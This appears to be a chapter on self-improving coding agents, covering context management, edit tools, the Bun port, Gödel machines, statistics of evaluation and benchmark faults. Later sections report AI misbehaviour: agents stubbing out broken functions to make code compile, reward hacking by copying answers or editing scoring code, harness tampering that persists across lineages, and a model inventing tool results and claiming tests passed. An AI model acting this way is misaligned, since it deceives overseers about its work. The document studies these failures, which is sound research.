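An agent working on a codebase larger than its context window usually reads only part of the code, so a change it makes in one file can break another file it never opened.

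Suppose an agent changes `run_command`, the function in its harness that runs shell commands. The function currently returns a command's output as text, and the agent makes it return a pair, a success code and the text, so that failed commands are easier to notice. Any code that uses the result now has to expect a pair.

The agent searches the harness for `run_command(`, finds six calls in four files, and updates all six. It misses a file that handles the model's tool requests because the function's name doesn't appear there. The code in that file looks up the requested tool by name in a table and calls the function listed for it. It then checks the length of the result and cuts anything over 20,000 characters, so that one long output cannot fill the context window.

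In Python, the length of a pair is always two, so after the edit the check never cuts anything, and the program reports no error. The agent's tests pass because their outputs are short. The new version fails only on tasks where a command prints a lot of text, and the log of such a failure shows a full context window but nothing that links it to the edit to `run_command`.

*Text search* takes little compute and works on any language, but it finds only the characters it is given. A search without the parenthesis would have found the table, and the agent could have followed the table to the missing file. But a broader search for a common name may return thousands of lines. Xia and colleagues describe a search tool, written by an agent, that skips irrelevant folders, shows the code around each match and stops after 20 matches. They consider the cap important for saving context. However, the agent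 won't see any later matches, which may include the code that breaks.

*Symbol search* uses a parser to analyse the structure of the code, so it can distinguish a call to a function from a comment that mentions it. It can list a function's definition and the places that refer to it. For `run_command`, it would list the six calls and the table, but probably not the code that uses the table, because the program receives the tool's name only while it is running. Symbol search also tends to miss references in configuration files or other programming languages.

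A *repository map* lists a codebase's files and the functions in each, usually without their code. At 20 tokens an entry, a map of 5,000 functions takes 100,000 tokens, so maps of larger codebases have to leave entries out, for example by keeping only the functions that the most other files use. The agent could have learned from a map that the harness has a file for handling tool requests, but not that this file measures the length of a result.

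### Keeping less in the window

The agent could also give the reading to sub-agents like SICA's. Ten sub-agents could each read 500,000 tokens and return a one-page summary, together covering five million tokens without filling any single window. But the main agent sees only the summaries. If it asks which files call `run_command`, a sub-agent can read the request handler in full and correctly leave it out of the answer. To learn about the handler, the main agent would have to ask what might break if tools stopped returning text, and it would probably think to ask that only if it already suspected this kind of bug.

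*Compaction* replaces the older part of a session with a summary that the model writes. This makes room for more steps but loses details, such as the exact wording of an error or the reason for rejecting an earlier fix. It can also preserve a mistake. If the summary wrongly lists all callers of `run_command` as updated, the agent is less likely to check them again.

*Pruning* deletes material without summarising it. Old tool outputs are the obvious candidates, because the agent can usually rerun the commands that produced them. Pruning can also prevent errors by removing an outdated copy of a file that the agent has since edited. It becomes a problem when the agent needs something from a deleted output and no longer has any sign that the output existed.

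Both methods change the beginning of the text, so the provider has to reprocess everything after the change. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, deleting 10,000 tokens from near the start of a 100,000-token session raises the next step's input cost from about $0.04 to $0.90. The deletion then saves $0.004 a step, so it takes more than 200 steps to pay for itself. Replacing all 100,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary costs about $0.29, most of it for writing the summary, and saves nearly $0.04 a step, so it pays for itself within eight steps. When caching is cheap, small deletions therefore make sense mainly to improve accuracy or free up space.

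*Written notes*, which the agent saves as files outside the window, survive compaction. A note stating that the request handler requires every tool to return text would have prevented the bug. But notes go out of date, and this one will mislead the agent if it later rewrites the handler to accept pairs.

### Editing tools

A model's edit format also affects how much text the model has to write and what can go wrong. One example is a change to one line of a 1,000-line file, again at ten tokens a line.

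| Way of editing | Tokens the model writes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the whole file | about 10,000 | The model drops or alters another line while copying |
| Replace one passage with another | about 60 | The old passage does not match the file exactly, or occurs more than once |
| Write a diff, which marks lines to remove and add and includes a few neighbouring lines | about 100 | The line numbers or neighbouring lines are wrong |

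At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price of $40 per million tokens, overwriting a 10,000-token file costs 40 cents, while replacing only the changed text costs about a quarter of a cent. Overwriting also uses another 10,000 tokens of the context window, because the new copy of the file stays in the session.

The difference in errors probably matters more than the difference in price. A model that miscopied one line in 10,000 would damage about one in ten files of this length, and the overwriting tool would save the damaged file without reporting an error. A good replacement tool rejects an edit when it can't find the old passage, so the model can try again. A diff tool may also reject a bad edit, but some allow inexact line numbers and may apply the change in the wrong place. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both began with overwriting and later built more precise tools.

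A replacement tool can also fail silently. Xia and colleagues point out that `sed`, a standard command for replacing text, returns a success code even when the file doesn't contain the text to be replaced. An agent may then run the tests, see the same failure and conclude that its repair was wrong, although the file never changed. One of the editing tools their agent wrote for itself prints a warning when this happens.

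### Live-SWE-agent: building tools during a task

That editing tool came from Live-SWE-agent, which Xia and colleagues released in November 2025. They started from mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command shell, and changed just two things. The opening instructions now explain how to create a tool, which is a script that the agent writes and runs. After every step, the harness also prompts the model to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.

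Many of the resulting tools search, display or edit files, but others were written for a single problem. For an issue in a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script that converted MARC files, which store publication records in a specialised format, into readable text. Xia and colleagues argue that a developer could not easily supply such tools in advance, because the need for them appears only partway through a repair. They also argue that a long list of unused tools can mislead the model.

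On all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent did better than mini-SWE-agent with each of four models:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The gains of three to five points are modest but consistent. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 24 more issues, and the average cost per issue rose from $0.56 to $0.68. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems, the agent solved 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for the much larger SWE-agent. That difference of about 16 problems could be due to chance.

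It is less clear that the tools themselves produced the gains. In a test on 50 issues, mini-SWE-agent solved 62%. Adding the instructions about tools raised this to 64%, and adding the reflection message raised it to 76%. The agent created about three tools per issue with or without the message, so stopping to reflect may have helped in some other way. A version that reflects but creates no tools would have tested this, but Xia and colleagues do not report one. The size of the gain is also doubtful, since the same model improved by 14 points on these 50 issues but by less than five on the full 500.

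The added instructions made weaker models do worse. GPT-5-Nano's score on the 50 issues fell from 44% to 14% because it did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. The ability to improve a harness evidently depends on the model inside it.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after finishing each issue. Zhou and colleagues count reuse within a single task as a form of self-evolution, but an agent that starts every task from the same 100 lines of code cannot build on improvements it made in earlier tasks. Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools for later tasks as future work.

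### Porting Bun

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used coding agents to translate it from Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and many of Bun's crashes came from releasing it too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, using an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, and merged the finished translation after 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in a favorable estimate, though he also lists the port's mistakes in detail.

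The codebase would have filled nearly six context windows, but no agent needed to read all of it. Its 1,448 files averaged 370 lines, or about 3,700 tokens, so an agent could easily fit one file, its translation and a set of shared instructions in its context window.

Much of the preparation went into those instructions. Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and the model wrote the results into a guide. A separate workflow then examined every field of every data structure to determine how long its contents had to stay in memory. This often depends on code in other files, so an agent translating a single file often could not have worked it out. The workflow recorded the answers in a table that all the translating agents could consult. The guide and the table were written notes of the kind described above, prepared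 in advance.

After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on every file. Within about two minutes they were interfering with one another, because several were running version-control commands that set aside or reset everyone's uncommitted work. He banned those commands and divided the job among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. Two other agents reviewed each translation. They saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

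The first draft took less than two days, and none of it worked. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, called crates, but the original code had circular dependencies, meaning parts that depended on each other. No agent could resolve these one file at a time, so one workflow had to decide where the interdependent code should go and another had to move it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors.

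These errors were easier to divide than the problem that caused them, because each message included a file and a line. The harness could group the errors by crate and file and hand them out to 64 agents. In the `run_command` example, the agent got no warning that its edit had broken a distant file. A strict compiler reports many such breaks, but far from all of them.

Bun's tests caught many of the rest. They are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On Linux, the final run checked nearly 1.4 million conditions, and Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests.

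The port still introduced 19 known regressions, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion (a check that something is true) also updated the record of which files to reload during development. Zig ran the code inside the assertion in every build. Rust's version removes it from release builds, so reloading sometimes failed in the released program while developers' own builds worked. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 for a block size that should have been 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The error was in a single line and caused problems only in users' projects that were large enough to exceed the new limit.

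Dividing the work also meant a lot of rereading. The agents processed 5.9 billion uncached input tokens and 72 billion cached ones, equivalent to reading the original code more than 14,000 times. The total bill was about $165,000. Without caching, the cached tokens alone would have cost $720,000 at $10 per million input tokens, the price of the later Claude Fable 5.1.

The coding agent Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and its typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched the installed Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. Agents running in Claude Code had therefore rewritten a layer of the software that Claude Code runs on. This extends the first premise to a production system with hundreds of thousands of lines, but Sumner chose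 the project, divided it up, watched the output for most of the 11 days and had the workflows changed when they went wrong. When the agents were making crates compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones, he added a rule for the reviewers to stop it.

The port was also unusually easy to divide and check. The old program specified what each new file should do, and the boundaries between files hardly had to change. When the two versions behaved differently, the Zig version was normally right. An agent redesigning its own harness has no finished version to copy. Its changes to prompts, memory and tools may make one another more or less effective, and the new version may compile and pass every test but still be a worse coding agent than the old one.

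## Establishing that a change is an improvement

An agent that redesigns its own harness without a finished version to copy needs another way to tell whether the new version is better. The second premise of the argument is that the agent can tell.

The strictest standard is mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The systems that researchers have since built around language models all rely on weaker evidence.

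### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite bad, and a proof searcher. The machine can rewrite both.

The proof searcher works from *axioms*, statements that it takes to be true. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, and what code the machine started with. They also define a *utility function*, which measures success. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect between the present time *t* and the end of its life *T*:

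$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it is worthwhile. The machine runs the rewrite only when it has proved a *target theorem* of the form

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

Before a Gödel machine rewrites its code, it must prove that switching now is better than keeping its present code and waiting for any alternative it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, as long as its axioms are consistent. But if the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

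Some proofs that a change is an improvement might be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine only has to show that the rewrite will save more time over the machine's lifetime than it takes to make. It doesn't have to calculate the utility of making the change or of leaving the code as it is.

Finding even an easy proof could take a very long time. The initial searcher runs every possible proof-writing program in turn and gives longer programs exponentially less time. Schmidhuber proves that this is slower than the best such program by at most a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If the programming language has 20 instructions and the best program is 50 instructions long, it is 20<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>65</sup>. The machine could later replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after the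 slow one had found a proof that the change was an improvement.

### Why a coding agent cannot meet this standard

Suppose an agent proposes adding a line to its prompt that tells the model to reproduce each bug before fixing it. To meet Schmidhuber's standard, the agent would have to prove that the line increases its success on all future work.

A coding agent has no suitable axioms for proving that a change to itself is an improvement. Anyone with a copy of the underlying model's weights could describe its arithmetic exactly, but nobody knows how to use those billions of numbers to prove how the model will respond to a new instruction. The only practical way to find out is to run it. The agent also has no axioms that describe next month's bug reports or define a good repair.

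A complete description would still not give the agent a general method for judging programs. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether a program will accept 29 February as a date. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P to the end and then accepts 29 February. The new program accepts the date only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. *Rice's theorem* extends the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

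Rice's theorem is a less serious problem than the missing axioms. It rules out a checker that works for every program, but proofs about particular programs are still possible, and an agent can choose to write code that is easy to reason about. Schmidhuber also argues that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. With a fixed list of tasks and a time limit, the agent can test the new version by running it.

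#### Can a proof system vouch for itself?

Another difficulty arises if the new version will also rely on proofs. To approve it, the old version would like to argue that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same proof system *T*, then *T* has to vouch for itself. *Löb's theorem* severely limits this:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

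Here ⊢ means "proves", and □<sub>T</sub>φ means "*T* proves φ". In words, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". For example, φ could be the false statement 0 = 1. If *T* could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1, so its axioms would be contradictory.

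*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a self-modifying agent with an untrusted component that suggests actions and a simple verifier that accepts only actions that come with valid proofs. A person can approve this design by reasoning that the verifier accepts only proved claims and that proved claims are true. The agent cannot use the same reasoning to approve a successor with the same proof system, even when the rewrite is obviously safe.

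They argue that Gödel machines face this obstacle too. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were contradictory, the unchanged machine could "prove" anything and might, by luck, adopt the best possible rewrite. The machine therefore cannot prove that any particular rewrite is better than staying as it is. This argument conflicts with Schmidhuber's claim that a faster subroutine may be easy to justify. His theorem about the machine assumes that its axioms are consistent, but the machine cannot prove this itself.

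An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving each new version a slightly weaker proof system than the last, but an agent that starts seven levels above the weakest system can rewrite itself only seven times. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

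Simply adding an axiom of self-trust leads to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent that must eventually press a button reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proof that a later version will. Waiting therefore seems safe, so every version waits and the button is never pressed.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid Löb's obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time. But Fallenstein and Soares describe an earlier probabilistic system that was still subject to the procrastination paradox. A coding agent that tests its successors on tasks avoids both problems because it doesn't try to prove anything, but it can never be certain that a successor is better.

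#### Proofs about small parts

Formal proof is still useful for parts of a harness that programmers can specify exactly. Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. A programmer could prove that an editing tool changes only the specified passage, or that a file-writing function never writes outside its folder.

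Type checkers prove simpler facts automatically. In the `run_command` example, if the harness had declared that every tool in its table returns text, a type checker would have rejected the version that returned a pair. But a part can meet its specification without improving the agent. For example, a search tool may provably return the first 20 matches in alphabetical order, as specified, when the agent needs the 21st.

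### Four weaker tests

The easiest requirement to check is that the new version starts and can still edit a file. Almost half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's candidates failed this check. A version can pass it and still be worse than its predecessor. For example, an edit might make the harness report that tests have passed whenever the test command finishes, even if some tests failed. The new version would start and edit files normally, but it would stop working on repairs that were still wrong.

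*Unit tests*, which run one function and compare the result with the expected one, would catch this fault if one of them gave the tool a failing test as input. They are much less useful for changes whose effect depends on how the model behaves. For example, an agent might add a memory that finds the most similar past bug and shows the model how it was fixed. Unit tests can confirm that the memory returns the most similar bug, but not reveal that similar symptoms often have different causes, or that the model now copies the old fix without looking for the new cause.

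An evaluator can also rerun tasks that earlier versions solved, which programmers call *regression testing*. This might reveal the misleading memory, but the results are hard to interpret because a model's output varies between runs. If an agent solves each of 30 tasks with 90% probability, an identical copy has only a 4% chance of solving all 30. A rule against losing any task would reject nearly every identical copy, while a more lenient rule misses small real losses. Regression tests also miss faults in work that the tasks don't cover. If a new editing tool converts tabs to spaces, the agent may still edit Python correctly but break every Makefile, a build file in which tabs are part of the syntax.

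All these tests detect damage, so a useless change can pass them. A higher benchmark score is the first direct evidence of improvement, but it can mislead. For example, an agent might add the instruction "make the smallest edit that fixes the reported case". More of its patches may then pass the benchmark's tests, although some fix one copy of a faulty rule and leave three others in place. The score may also rise by chance.

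### How many tasks it takes

An agent that solves a fraction *p* of all tasks of some kind will solve a somewhat different fraction of any sample. The typical size of this error is the *standard error*:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of tasks in the sample. For an agent that solves half of all tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200.

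Comparing two versions is harder because both scores contain errors. Researchers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, known as 80% *power*, while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the true success rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each version then has to attempt about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

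tasks. For a gain from 50% to 52%, this comes to about 9,800 tasks per version, nearly 20 times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

| Tasks per version | Standard error of one score at 50% | Gain from 50% with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 26 points |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 24 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 9 points |
| 9,800 | 0.5 points | 2 points |

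These figures assume that each version attempts a separate sample of tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks is more efficient, because only the tasks on which their results differ help show which is better. If the versions get different results on 10% of tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,000 tasks. If they differ on 20%, it takes about 3,900. Even two runs of an unchanged agent differ on some tasks, which limits how much using the same tasks helps.

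Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, criticise the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing versions of its agent on different random tasks, which gave some versions high scores just because their tasks were easier.

Detecting gains of 2 points matters because a mature harness probably improves mostly in small steps. Live-SWE-agent's tools and reflection message together raised its scores by only 3 to 5 points.

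### Why the winner looks better than it is

The more candidates a search tests, the more luck is likely to have inflated the best score. Suppose 80 candidates all have a true success rate of 50% and each attempts its own sample of 60 tasks. The highest of 80 random errors is, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above zero. The top candidate will therefore score about 65%, an apparent gain of roughly 15 points even though the search found no real improvement.

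The highest-scoring of many candidates tends to look better than it is, though less so if all the candidates attempt the same 60 tasks, since an easy set then raises every candidate's score. Fu and colleagues ran each of four agents on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks four times, and the standard deviations of the agents' scores ranged from 1.4 to 4.8 points. With that much variation between runs, the best of 80 equally good candidates would look about 3 to 12 points better than it is.

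A noisy search can still make progress. Suppose the true success rates of the 80 candidates do differ, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and each candidate again attempts its own 60 tasks. The winner will score about 17 points above average, but its true success rate will be only about 3 points above average. An agent that keeps this winner has improved, but it will greatly overestimate its progress if it takes the score at face value.

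#### What this means for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The overall gains of both systems are too large to be luck. SICA started at 17% on a set of 50 SWE-bench tasks and reached a best score of 53%. Fifteen changes with no real effect would have produced a best score of about 26% on average. (A score of 17% isn't possible on exactly 50 pass-or-fail tasks, so some scores may be based on a different number of tasks.) The Darwin Gödel Machine started at 20% and reached 50%, with 41 candidates taking the 60-task test. If the changes in those 41 candidates had no real effect, the best score would have been about 31% on average.

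The effects of individual edits are much less certain. SICA's score went from 44% to 27% to 53% in three successive versions, and the standard error of each of those differences is more than 9 points. With that much noise, a 17-point fall would be unusual in any single step, but it is not surprising to see one in 15 steps. An agent that used these scores to judge which edits had helped would probably misjudge some of them.

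The evidence that the full Darwin Gödel Machine outperforms a version with a fixed improver is also weaker on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, the full system scored 38% and the fixed-improver version scored 28%, a difference of five tasks out of 50, or about one standard error.

#### Staged evaluation and fresh tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged evaluation saves money, but its short early tests also eliminate some good candidates. On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues required a candidate to solve at least five of ten tasks before it could attempt 50. If those ten tasks are typical, an agent that solves half of all tasks will fail this stage 38% of the time, and one that solves only 30% will pass it 15% of the time.

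Testing in stages can also inflate a candidate's score, because lucky results from one stage are counted again in the next. On SWE-bench, the 200 tasks in the longest test included the 60 used to decide whether the candidate qualified for it. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 45% happens to solve 36 of those 60 tasks. If it then solves 63 of the other 140, which is 45%, its combined score will be 49.5%. Scoring only the 140 new tasks would avoid this bias and give 45%.

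The general remedy is to use one set of results to choose the winner and another to measure it. Fu and colleagues retested the winners of searches that relied on benchmark scores. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent had scored 40.0% and the winner 51.7%. In three further runs, the winner scored 38.3%, 45.0% and 43.3%, so most of its lead over the starting agent disappeared. The runner-up had scored 48.3% during the search but averaged 51% when retested, which suggests that the search had picked the wrong agent.

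The same thing happened on TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that agents carry out in a command shell. The winner had solved 19 of 50 tasks during the search, compared with 14 for the starting agent. When Fu and colleagues ran both three times on the full set of 89 tasks, each solved 26 on average.

Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test of their best agents, using a benchmark that was not used in the search. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, and that difference is very unlikely to be luck. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. If both scores come from 200 tasks, the difference is only nine tasks and could easily be chance.

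### Judging code to save on tests

Testing is expensive. In the Polyglot experiments by Fu and colleagues, writing a new version cost about $0.12, while testing it on 50 tasks cost about $6 and took 2.6 hours of processor time. Their system, SIFT, uses a language model to read the code and judge which versions deserve further work, so most of the search can proceed without waiting for benchmark runs.

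A new version first attempts four easy tasks. If it passes, the judge compares it with up to ten of the strongest existing versions, one pair at a time. The judge reads the code of both versions, but sees neither the benchmark tasks nor any results, and picks the one it considers more likely to do well. Each comparison costs about four cents. SIFT combines the outcomes using the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every version *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> such that

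$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}.$$

A version with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. SIFT uses only the resulting ranks. If a version has rank *b* with the judge and rank *a* on the benchmark, counting the best as 0, and has already been a parent *v* times, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-(a+b)}}{1+v}.$$

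The search assigns each new version its parent's score until that version has been benchmarked, so it can build on the version immediately. It benchmarks the most promising versions first.

#### What SIFT saves

With o3-mini as the coding model and GPT-5.4 as the judge, SIFT raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 35.1%. Three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% after 80 candidates, while SIFT needed no more than 30 candidates. Fu and colleagues report in one place that a run used $150 and 42 processor hours, and in another that it used $87 and 59 hours, but both are low. With a different coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, SIFT used 224 processor hours, about a tenth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's total.

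The savings are better established than the higher scores. The model that wrote SIFT's edits was slightly stronger than the original Darwin Gödel Machine's model, which was no longer available. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, SIFT scored 31.1% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 30.5%, a difference of one or two tasks. Most of the speedup came from writing and testing versions in parallel, which doesn't require a judge.

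#### What the judge misses

The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.72 on TerminalBench (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). A weaker judge, GPT-5, did almost as well overall. But a search has to choose its final winner from the judge's top five, and within that group GPT-5 ordered pairs correctly only half the time, the same as chance.

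The judge also favored cautious edits. It ranked one SWE-bench agent above another, citing the risk that the second would put an edit in the wrong place, but the second scored higher on average over four runs.

In other cases the judge detected faults that a score could not reveal. The highest-scoring TerminalBench agent in the judged search had a new component for checking its own work, but it was switched off by default. The agent also had a command shell that was described as keeping its state between commands but started afresh each time. When retested, that agent solved an average of 25 out of 89 tasks, slightly worse than the starting agent. The agent the judge preferred had solved one fewer task during the search but averaged nearly 33 when retested. This is encouraging, though it comes from only one search.

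The choice of judge matters for the second premise. With o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT reached 29.8% without a judge and 31.6% when GPT-5-Mini, which also wrote the edits, judged them, a difference of about four tasks. The best result, 35.1%, depended on a stronger model from outside the agent, so it is poor evidence that an agent can recognise its own improvements. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and still use benchmark runs to validate the final agents.

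### When the benchmark itself is wrong

More tasks and fresh tests reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the tests reject good repairs or accept bad ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes audits of the two most widely used benchmarks for coding agents. The company concluded that SWE-bench Verified had basic design faults and *contamination*, meaning models may have seen the tasks or their solutions during training. It decided that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured software development skill and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

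OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of it. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter did not flag.

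Some faults cause the benchmark to reject good repairs. A test may require a function name that the task description never mentions, or the description may point to the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers' and agents' reviews differed most on this second kind of fault. The engineers chose it more often than any other label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review gave it to only 4.1%. Agents may therefore be worse than engineers at noticing tests that are too easy, which is a concern if agents are to write the tests for their successors.

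Models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of the repairs on those tasks may be good, but a search guided by this benchmark could favour a version of the agent that is better at guessing unstated requirements over one that is better at fixing software.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

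A repair can also pass a sound test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. They were not told whether a patch came from a person or a model.

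Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided all the acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on SWE-bench's automated tests. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

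Maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests for poor style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Valid patches seem to have rarely failed the tests in this sample. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed, they found a valid one for only one issue out of 27.

The study has limitations. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write more acceptable patches. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do and expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems.

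Better prompting is a change to the harness, so a self-improving agent could in principle discover it. But if its evaluator counts only passing tests, a version gets no credit for writing cleaner patches. This also affects the agent's own code, because each version inherits its parent's edits and has to read and extend them. An evaluator could add maintainers' reviews, but with 80 candidates writing 60 patches each, the maintainers would have to read 4,800 patches.

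## When the agent exploits or overfits its own tests

If an evaluator counts only passing tests, a self-improving agent can raise its score in two ways without getting better at fixing software.

*Overfitting* means that a change helps with the test tasks but not with others. Suppose half the test tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the agent adds to its prompt a list of the Django files where bugs usually turn up. It then correctly fixes more Django bugs, but the list is useless in any other project. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing the work. An agent might find a finished repair in the test environment and copy it, or change the scoring code so that failures count as passes.

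Overfitting and reward hacking look the same on a chart of scores, but they need different checks. Fresh tasks expose overfitting, because knowledge of Django's files doesn't help with them. They may not expose reward hacking. If every task in a benchmark comes with its answer in the same place, an agent that copies answers will do just as well on tasks it has never seen, so somebody has to look at how it got the score.

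### Why selection favours both

Neither failure requires a model that is trying to cheat. A search keeps the edits that raise the score, whatever the reason for the rise. The change in score from one edit is roughly

$$\Delta S = g + b + h + \varepsilon,$$

where *g* is the general improvement, *b* the benefit that applies only to the test tasks, *h* the gain from exploits and ε luck. The search sees only the sum. Suppose, leaving exploits and luck aside, that the general effects of edits average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the task-specific effects average zero with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent and normally distributed, only a fifth of the winner's gain will be general on average, because each part contributes in proportion to its variance.

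Exploits are probably rarer than this but raise the score more. If one edit in 100 opens a loophole, a search that tries 80 edits has a 55% chance of finding at least one, and later versions then inherit it. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents, an exploit that lifts a version's score from 30% to 50% makes it about four times as likely to become a parent.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such edits in the records of real self-improving agents. They use "harness tampering" to mean edits that produce illusory gains as well as edits that break rules, such as those on authorisation. They found tampering consistently in runs of different agents, and it often persisted in the lineage of the best agent. This fits the account above, although a harmful edit can also survive because the same lineage contains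 useful edits.

### The hallucination experiment

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a well-documented case. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling any tool. In one log, the model reported that six tests of Django's database code had all passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why they were so fast, though it had run none of them. According to Sakana AI, the agent later proceeded as if its changes had passed, because such a log becomes part of the model's context.

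The researchers had the system try to remove this fault. They kept the setup of the main SWE-bench experiment but changed the score and gave each version only three tasks, reasoning that a version that invents tool results on one task will probably invent them on others.

The harness detected invented tool calls by writing special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant the model was imitating a tool call. Each task was worth up to two points. An agent earned one point if its log had no invented calls, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The second requirement presumably kept the agent from getting full marks by not using tools at all. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

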